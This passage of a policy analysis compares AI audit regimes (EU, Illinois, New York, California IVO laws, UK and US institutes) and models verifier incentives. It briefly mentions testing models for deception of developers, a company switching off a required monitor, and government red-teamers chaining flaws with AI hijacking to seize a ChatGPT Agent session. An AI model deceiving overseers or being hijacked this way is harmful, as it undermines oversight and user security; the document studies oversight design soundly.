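Under the Code, developers commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, the EU's term for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already proved acceptable, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

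The exemption for similar models saves scarce expertise. If Larch 3.1 differs from Larch 3 only in its tone, a second full evaluation would waste weeks that a team could spend on a riskier model. But Larch decides whether to claim the exemption, and an outside evaluation would have helped test whether the models are as similar as it claims. Larch has to justify its claim to the EU's AI Office, which can dispute it.

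The exemption for developers that can't find evaluators weakens the guarantee of demand, because a shortage excuses them from the testing that might have paid for more evaluators. The drafters probably couldn't have avoided this entirely, since a rule that nobody can obey would keep models out of Europe. A developer that plans a launch in three weeks will find fewer evaluators available than one that starts looking three months ahead, so the exemption's effect depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable efforts".

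The Code also requires the developer to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. The developer can't retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These protections come close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed. However, the developer selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, so a researcher it hasn't selected may get no protection.

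Before a model goes on sale, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes any available external evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can ask for more. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Code, developers publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, so the public may see much less.

The European rules cover tests of the model, while the Illinois rules cover whether a company follows its own safety framework. An Illinois audit would find nothing wrong at a company that followed a weak framework perfectly, even if its model did badly on a dangerous-knowledge test. A company could also get good results from European evaluators and then switch off a monitor that its framework requires, which an Illinois auditor would be more likely to catch.

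### Disclosure in New York and a promise in Washington

The RAISE Act amendments (New York State Senate, 2026) require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that hired no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

Even that could help customers tell a developer that hides a bad audit from one that was never audited, since both must give some account of outside involvement. But the developer summarises the results itself, so a customer may learn that Larch used an evaluator without learning what the evaluator thought. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules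 under the Act, so the details could still change.

The White House Accord's written terms go further than New York's. Each signatory agrees to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories will meet to set standards themselves.

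A signatory could satisfy the White House's AI Accord with a three-day review that only its board reads, or it could commission a year-long investigation. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the Accord as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Illinois would let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules required equivalent independent audits, but the Accord would presumably not qualify because it is voluntary.

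### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of audit laws that leave too much to the companies they regulate. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

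In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers without a report didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters have the final say. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

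The reports they found had suspiciously good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers often treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, or they may have stopped using it, and only the second would be a success for the law.

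For another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The interviewees said it was difficult to get data from employers and software vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. By April 2026 the city was rebuilding its enforcement, according to *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026).

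A missing audit should be easier to notice in Illinois than in New York City. The Illinois law covers only a handful of companies, and its revenue and computing thresholds leave less room for interpretation than New York City's phrase "substantially assists". A state agency will also publish a list of registered developers, which anyone could compare with the published reports. Europe's exemptions depend more on the developer's judgment, so a missing audit is more likely to go unnoticed there, as in New York City, unless the AI Office checks developers' claims.

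### Inspecting the auditors

Requiring an audit does little good if nobody checks the auditor's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

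Researchers can't easily compare American auditors with and without inspections, because the law covers all of them. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux instead studied foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors couldn't all be inspected because some governments, including China's, refused to admit the inspectors. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

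A 2017 study of internal-control audits by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox gives some reason to think that the additional warnings reflected real problems, not just more nervous auditors. Audit firms whose inspections had found more deficiencies went on to issue more adverse opinions, and they issued them to clients whose accounts did contain misstatements. Investors also seem to have trusted reported earnings more after inspections began. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising earnings news from then on.

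However, inspections have not made auditing reliable. The PCAOB found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also try to cheat inspections, as KPMG did when it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review and reworked some of the files in advance. In 2019, it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

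The evidence for inspections is still better than the evidence for most other remedies, and it fits with the results from Gujarat, where the new system included backchecks. Someone inspecting an AI audit could read the auditor's notes and check whether the auditor had seen the logs it cited. But a PCAOB inspector can also compare an audit with detailed professional standards. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for frontier AI safety.

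### Whether the tests are ready

Critics expect audits required by law to produce mere paperwork because standards are lacking. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, a law that requires a deception test will produce a test that doesn't reliably measure deception. Developers would then train models to pass that test, and officials might keep requiring it for years after researchers had found a better one. Customers might also take a finding of "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe.

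Some parts of auditing are much more mature than deception testing. An auditor can already establish whether Larch ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it sells, and whether its incident log matches its engineers' records. Illinois mostly requires checks of this kind, which is a good argument for starting with its requirements. However, a company could pass these checks even if its tests were inadequate.

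Europe asks for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, to try to keep its requirements current. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but a developer and a regulator can disagree for a long time about what counts as state of the art. A workable compromise might be to require specific evidence, such as logs and test transcripts, and let auditors choose the tests as long as they explain their choice. A later team could then at least reanalyse the evidence with better methods.

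Waiting for mature tests also delays learning, because auditors learn partly by doing audits. The PCAOB began inspecting audit firms before it knew the best way to do it. But the profession it oversaw already had decades of experience, and new AI evaluators learning on the job will make mistakes that financial auditors wouldn't.

### Whether small developers can afford it

A fixed audit cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% from a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.002% from one with $50 billion. In a 2010 paper on financial regulation, Peter Iliev compared American companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, because those below could delay compliance with new rules on internal controls. The rules made reported earnings more cautious, but on balance they reduced the market value of small companies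 because of their costs.

Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The remaining burden looks small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and few companies would keep their revenue below $500 million to save $1 million. Staff time could matter more than the fee, particularly if other states require slightly different audits and a developer has to repeat the work for each.

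But the exemption means that a new company with billions of dollars from investors could train one of the most dangerous models in the world before it had much revenue, and Illinois wouldn't require an audit. The EU's rules for the most advanced models handle this case better because they depend on the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it.

### Whether there are enough auditors

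A mandate could also spread scarce auditors too thinly. Suppose the field can supply 30 team-weeks of auditing a year, which would give three leading developers ten weeks each without a mandate, or ten developers three weeks each with one. If each developer has one serious flaw, and auditors who haven't yet found it have a 20% chance of doing so each week, they will find it 89% of the time in ten weeks and 49% of the time in three.

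| Expected flaws found, weighted by harm | Three developers, ten weeks each | Ten developers, three weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally harmful | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Leaders' flaws four times as harmful | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| All equally harmful, first two weeks of every audit go on preparation | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Spreading the work finds more flaws if all the developers are equally dangerous and the auditors can start testing immediately. It does worse if the leaders' flaws are more than about 2.8 times as harmful as the others', or if each team needs two weeks to learn a company's systems. Both seem plausible for frontier AI, which favours a high threshold at first. Since only a few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, auditors there wouldn't have to divide their time among many developers.

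Audits start almost 18 months after the Act's signing, which gives the field time to train people. With a fixed date, an audit company can hire staff knowing that customers will need audits. But the guaranteed market is small. If six developers each bought a $1 million audit each year, they would spend $6 million a year in total, less than METR spent in 2024 and a small fraction of what Anthropic plans to invest in its work with Accenture. The mandate will probably attract accounting and consulting firms that can add AI audits to an existing business, and do less for specialists who would have to build a business around those audits.

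Those specialists could even lose work. If Larch's engineers can spare only four weeks a year for outsiders, and the compulsory audit takes three, Larch may tell METR it has no time for a deeper investigation. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting a sufficiently thorough voluntary investigation count towards the annual audit, but it would have to decide which investigations were thorough enough.

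## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A legislature could license private firms to make judgments about thoroughness. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who works on the design of regulation, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed such a system, known as a regulatory market. American laws and bills usually call the firms independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which opposes current versions of the idea, summarises the case for it: officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, fixed rules soon go out of date, private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their tests.

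### How a regulatory market would work

For Larch, the system would have four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might require that Larch 3 give an untrained person no more help in making a dangerous virus than a web search does. It doesn't prescribe the tests.
2. The government licenses several private verifiers, and each develops its own tests and detailed rules.
3. Larch has to hire one of them. The verifier can order changes and might also have the power to fine Larch.
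4. The government checks whether each verifier's clients achieve the outcome. A verifier whose clients fall short can lose its licence.

Larch can't make compliance easier by promising less, as it could in Illinois. It could still look for the verifier with the easiest tests, and only the fourth step stops verifiers from competing to offer easy tests.

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a voluntary version. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a developer that opts in gets partial protection from lawsuits and must keep its certificate. The verifier cannot impose fines or other intermediate penalties, so its only serious sanction is to drop a paying client.

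### A game between verifiers and developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should reward verifiers in such a market. Each verifier first decides whether to pay for the good tools and staff that make it high-quality. A high-quality verifier catches unsafe companies with some probability, while a low-quality one catches none. Companies see which kind they have and then choose to be safe always, never, or only under a high-quality verifier.

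Two companies race for a prize worth 100 per unit of development time. Safety costs each of them 1. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If a verifier catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow to half the safe speed. The table shows what Larch earns in one of the paper's main scenarios. The figures follow the paper's formulas, except that the speed advantage is restored in one entry where the paper omits it.

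| Larch's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, low-quality verifier | 49 | −1 |
| Unsafe, low-quality verifier | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, high-quality verifier (catches 60%) | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe, high-quality verifier (catches 60%) | 44 | 19 |

With a low-quality verifier, Larch does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both companies get 30 when they could have had 49. A high-quality verifier makes safety the better choice for Larch. With these numbers, the verifier has to catch about 40% of unsafe companies for that to happen.

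In Bova and colleagues' model, high-quality verification costs a verifier 1 more than low-quality verification, so no verifier will choose it without a reward. The researchers compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 per company. A bounty pays the verifier only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A vigilant incentive pays every verifier, but the government takes the money back if the verifier misses unsafe behaviour.

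| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality verifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes how companies that watch their verifier will behave. Under a bounty, a good verifier deters unsafe behaviour, finds nothing and earns nothing, so it does better by spending less. A larger bounty doesn't help. A bounty above about 1.7 would make quality profitable if companies were always unsafe, but they would become safe as soon as a good verifier arrived, and the bounties would stop.

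The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch. It makes quality worthwhile against companies that adapt if

payment > extra cost of quality / (1 − *q*²)

where *q* is the chance that a low-quality verifier catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the verifier has to catch both of two unsafe companies to keep its money. If *q* is zero, a payment just above 1 is enough. If *q* is 50%, the payment has to exceed 1.33.

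Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing better. Under the bounty, verifiers stopped investing and companies stayed unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, many verifiers invested, and the first row of the table helps explain why some didn't. Once every company is safe regardless, a verifier earns more by cutting quality, and unsafe companies can then return unnoticed. A separate problem, shown in the second row, is that good verifiers lose money when every company is already unsafe. A payment above about 2.8 would fix that, but would also sustain strict verification where the danger is small and caution mostly delays useful products.

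### The assumptions behind vigilant incentives

The case against bounties depends on companies being able to judge a verifier before they decide how to behave. That seems realistic. Larch would see how many people the verifier sent, which logs they asked for and whether their attacks on the model were any good.

The government is unlikely to discover every failure a verifier misses. If it discovers only one in ten, and good verification costs $1 million more per client than poor verification, the refundable payment has to exceed $10 million per client, because a poor verifier will keep the money nine times out of ten. If the government discovers one failure in a hundred, the payment has to exceed $100 million. Bova and colleagues stress that a regulatory market needs a government that can monitor AI companies well, so a state that licenses private verifiers still has to hire experts.

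The model also matches companies with verifiers, so a verifier cannot win more clients by being lenient. If Larch can choose its verifier, a lenient verifier can win clients as well as save money by doing poor work, and the payment has to outweigh both gains.

In the model, the government funds the incentive, while most actual proposals have the developer pay. A state could get a similar effect without spending its own money by holding back part of each developer's fee for several years and releasing it to the verifier only if no failure that the verifier missed comes to light. Small nonprofits might struggle to wait that long for their money.

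### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Much of the commentary on SB 813 describes earlier drafts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill originally would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later draft under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version in which a state commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for AI systems. The bill passed without any of these provisions. AI Frontiers incorrectly wrote that SB 813 itself had failed.

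The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider their expertise, staff and independence, and create procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their findings, have conflicts of interest or keep poor records. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do can pay market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the results.

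SB 813 therefore contains the second step of a regulatory market and little of the other three. It leads to standards for auditors but sets no outcome for AI models to meet. It also gives the agency little help in checking verifiers, because an IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and governance but not its audit findings. BSA, a software industry group, objected that lawmakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary and that the bill did too little to ensure auditors were competent.

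If someone sues Larch over harm from its model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The clause doesn't mention passing the audit, so Larch might cite one that went badly, although the other side would presumably ask to see the report. This gives Larch a much weaker reason to buy an audit than immunity would have, and a weaker reason to shop for a favourable one.

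AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must register with the state. Mondaq reports that auditors can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and can't evaluate their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of an audit can't join the audit team for 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years, so a later investigator could check whether they had been too lenient.

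These rules could exclude both commercial evaluators and those that take no fee. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks like the kind of interest that AB 1405 prohibits. METR takes no fee, but under SB 813 the agency is to consider whether an IVO has any operational dependence on the company it assesses. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of model access that OpenAI provided free. If the agency decides that this counts as dependence, METR would need to buy the access or find someone else to pay for it.

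### The order and the expert report

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 nine days after signing the laws. It brought the deadline for SB 813's designation rules forward from January 2028 to May 2027 and asked for advice on stronger measures. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), one idea under consideration is to require verifiers to work inside frontier developers. Hadfield was one of the four advisers.

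The resulting report, which the state released in November, comes much closer to a full regulatory market. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would then have the evidence to check a verifier's work, which neither Illinois nor SB 813 guarantees.

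The report also recommends considering whether state officials should assign auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure.

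The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This could discourage thorough audits. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $50,000 to a superficial $500,000 audit and $300,000 to a thorough $3 million one. A flat charge on each developer could raise the same money without adding more to the price of a thorough audit.

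None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but CalMatters does not quote him making any commitment on assigning auditors.

### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut passed its own law in the spring of 2026. AI Frontiers describes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Having at most five verifiers makes them easier to supervise but harder to replace.

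The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations, which would report to federal overseers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the verifier would have to determine whether a developer's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which Illinois doesn't require of auditors. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

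| | Status in December 2026 | Are audits compulsory? | Who selects and pays? | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Enacted | No | Developer | Courts may consider the audit, but it doesn't decide the case |
| AB 1405 | Enacted; auditors must register from 2029 | No | Developer | None of its own reported |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force | No | Leaves SB 813's arrangement in place | None reported |
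| California expert report | Recommendations only | Yes | State might select; developer pays | None reported |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | Apparently not | Typically the developer | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Yes, for the largest developers | Typically the developer | None reported |

Neither enacted scheme for independent verification organizations appears to require anyone to hire one. The two proposals that would require this differ mainly in whether developers could choose their own verifier.

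### Whether competition would reward leniency

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks verifiers will compete on speed and price and do no more safety work than the government's minimum rules require. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which the government also recognized. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

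In Hadfield and Clark's design, the main safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. In the earlier example, leniency gained the verifier $15 million and exposure carried a $50 million penalty, so leniency was profitable on average unless the chance of exposure was above 30%. If exposure also costs the verifier its licence, and with it five clients worth $15 million each, the total loss rises to $125 million and the threshold falls to 12%. If the state withdraws the licence only half the time, the threshold is about 17%.

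That is a real improvement, but a state may hesitate to withdraw a licence. If only two of Connecticut's five verifiers could test for biological risk, withdrawing one's licence would leave the other with a monopoly. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for a similar reason. For the worst AI risks, the actual chance of exposure may be far below even 12%.

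The threat therefore depends on how well the state checks outcomes. A regulator could check for everyday errors by comparing complaints or losses among the clients of different verifiers, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each client of a lenient one has a 2% chance. With five clients each, the lenient verifier would still have a 36% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 78% for the strict one. A regulator could learn more in one year by planting 20 flaws in test models. If the strict verifier caught 80% and the lenient one 50%, they would find 16 and 10 on average, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

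Supporters also argue that verifiers have expertise that agencies lack. But expertise helps only if a verifier has a reason to use it, and a skilled team can also defend a weak model more convincingly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* shows that much of the necessary expertise is still missing. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluation company, says she helps the client define what "good" means in every job. That makes sense when a carmaker wants to know whether its assistant distracts drivers, but it would be dangerous in a catastrophic-risk audit, because the developer paying for the test would also help set the pass mark.

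Fathom's remedy is accreditation, in which another body checks that verifiers follow rules on independence and good practice. Fathom quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who says accreditors are needed because an auditor paid by its client will always appear partial. Accreditation can catch an unqualified verifier or an obvious conflict of interest, but it will catch a biased judgment only if the accreditor re-examines the evidence, as American inspectors do with financial audits.

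Scholl's argument is weakest where the people relying on a certificate also bear the losses. A hospital group that will pay for Larch 3's mistakes has good reason to prefer a strict verifier. If it can tell which verifiers are strict, competition among them could raise standards. Fathom's evidence comes largely from businesses like this one, which want assurance about the AI they use. Scholl replies that some AI buyers may welcome a lax verifier because they don't bear all of the technology's risks. This reply is most plausible for catastrophes, because the victims would mostly be people with no connection to the buyer.

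He also rejects assigning verifiers at random, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But a state could make verifiers compete for its approval instead of the developer's. It could give more assignments to the team that found 16 planted flaws than to the one that found 10, and Larch would have no say in the choice. However, officials would have to design good tests of the verifiers, which takes much of the expertise the system was meant to buy from the private sector.

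Scholl calls the idea of leaving safety to independent verification organizations (IVOs) catastrophically flawed. For catastrophic risks, this criticism is fair where developers choose their verifier and the state never sees the findings. It is too strong for the version of the idea in California's expert report, if the state does assign the verifiers and retests some of their work.

### Signs of a drift toward leniency

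A high pass rate would not show that verifiers had become lenient. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a good verifier finds as little as a bad one that doesn't look, because companies behave when the verifier is good. Faster and cheaper audits would not show leniency either, since verifiers may have improved their tools.

The clearest sign that verifiers had become more lenient would be a growing gap between their results and those of a second team doing blind retests. Suppose verifiers pass 70% of the systems they examine in the first year, and the second team passes 65% of a random sample. Three years later the verifiers pass 95%, but the second team still passes 65%. Safer models would have raised both figures, so the verifiers have probably become more lenient, provided that the retests haven't become harder.

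To show that competition was the cause, the state would also need to know which verifiers were gaining clients. If those with the largest gaps kept winning business, particularly from developers that had just received a bad report from another verifier, Scholl would be right about the market. If they lost clients, customers or regulators would be rewarding strictness. California could start collecting this evidence in 2027 by recording every change of verifier and retesting a sample of certified systems, but SB 813 requires neither.

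## Evaluation bodies shared by many developers

Each licensed verifier would write its own tests and learn only about its own clients. A shared body could write one test, run it on every developer's models and tell all of them what it found. The British and American governments already run bodies that work partly this way, and developers have smaller arrangements of their own.

### Building a test once

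Suppose a good test of whether a model can help someone make a virus costs $3 million to build, mostly to pay virologists to write questions and to measure how well people do without the model. Running it costs another $200,000 per model. If five developers each commission their own test and run it on one model, they spend $16 million in total, while a shared body that builds one test and runs it on all five models spends $4 million.

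Scores from a shared evaluator would also be comparable. If Larch 3 gets 62% on its auditor's virology test and a rival's model gets 48% on a different one, nobody can tell which model is better at virology. Public money already funds some common tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the American standards agency would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.

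A shared body can also pass findings on more easily. If an attack works on Larch 3, the same team can try it on four other models the next day without revealing where it learned the attack, which five separate auditors bound by confidential contracts can't do.

If the body split its $4 million cost equally among the five developers, each would pay $800,000. A sixth developer that valued the test at $500,000 would stay out at anything near that price, even though testing its model would cost only $200,000. So it makes sense to charge each developer at most the running cost of its own test and to fund the $3 million fixed cost another way.

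Sharing an evaluation body saves much less on deeper audits. Reading Larch's incident logs and interviewing its engineers reveals little about other developers, so a shared body would have to repeat that work at every company. A shared test also becomes unreliable sooner if five developers, rather than one, can see the questions on their servers.

### Who can free ride and who can withhold money

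| Source of money | Who can benefit without paying | Who can withhold the money |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Foreign developers and the foreign public | The government or legislature of the day |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Developers abroad or below the size threshold, and the public | Nobody who owes it, although they can lobby for a lower rate |
| Voluntary dues | Any developer that doesn't join, and the public | Any member |
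| Philanthropy | Every developer and every government | Each donor |

Voluntary dues can survive some free riding. Suppose a shared programme costs $20 million a year and is worth $6 million to each of five developers. If all five split the cost, each pays $4 million and gains $2 million. If one developer leaves but still gets the benefits, it gains $6 million, while the other four each pay $5 million and gain $1 million. If a second left, the remaining three would each have to pay $6.7 million, which is more than the programme is worth to them, and it would collapse. The four therefore have a reason to stay, although each developer would gain most by being the only one to leave.

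The programme could discourage Larch from leaving by giving its findings only to members. This would work only if more than $4 million of the $6 million came from things a non-member can't get. Restricting the findings gives members a financial reason to keep them secret. Even without free riders, a club would buy less auditing than Samuelson's condition requires.

A levy solves the free-rider problem among the companies it covers. The board that inspects American financial auditors gets most of its money from mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. A tax-funded body depends on political support every year, and the two government institutes show how much that support can vary.

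### The British and American institutes

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| What it may get | Unreleased models, some without safeguards; internal safety policies | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards; tests in classified settings |
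| What the public gets | Research, methods and selected test results | No new reports on leading models since mid-2026 |

The British institute also received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million in October 2026. At the current rate of spending, the new money would last almost two years.

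OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what such institutes can do. From May 2025, British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They had prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI changed them. The two teams met about once a week.

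The American team examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI, producing an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A cybersecurity team with no knowledge of AI might have dismissed the flaws, which is a good argument for concentrating scarce specialists in one place.

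OpenAI chose what to publish about this work and had an obvious interest in showing that problems were fixed. It described fixes to its own products, so outsiders can't tell whether other developers learned of similar weaknesses. Sharing such findings across developers is a shared body's greatest advantage over a private auditor, but it is also the benefit with the least public evidence.

The American centre, CAISI, expanded its access in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to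 let US government test AI models*. But the centre had no permanent basis in law, so an administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links ten institutes, including the British and American ones. It has no power over developers and mostly produces shared methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, how to get a model to show its full ability, and which settings to record so that another team can compare results.

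Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because one gave it more time or better tools. A developer could then cite whichever score it preferred.

Members have also published advice. Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous data and successful attacks. France's institute suggests asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a cheap test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This is similar to the value-of-information reasoning applied earlier to Larch. The network can help a Kenyan evaluator test a model well, but it can't provide access to the model.

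### When politics decides who may test

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

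Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute's director told a parliamentary committee no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, though his team had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him conceding that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

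The best-funded institute in the world can lose access to a model because of a request from another country's government, and more money wouldn't prevent this. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would give the institute bargaining power, but it wouldn't cover models that a company sells only to Americans or uses only internally.

Britain's dependence also shows up in its budget. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a £165 million biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the gift may be worth more than the cash. The initiative is separate from the AI Security Institute, but if it ever has to report that one of these companies' models is dangerous, it will be in the same awkward position as an evaluator that relies on free computing.

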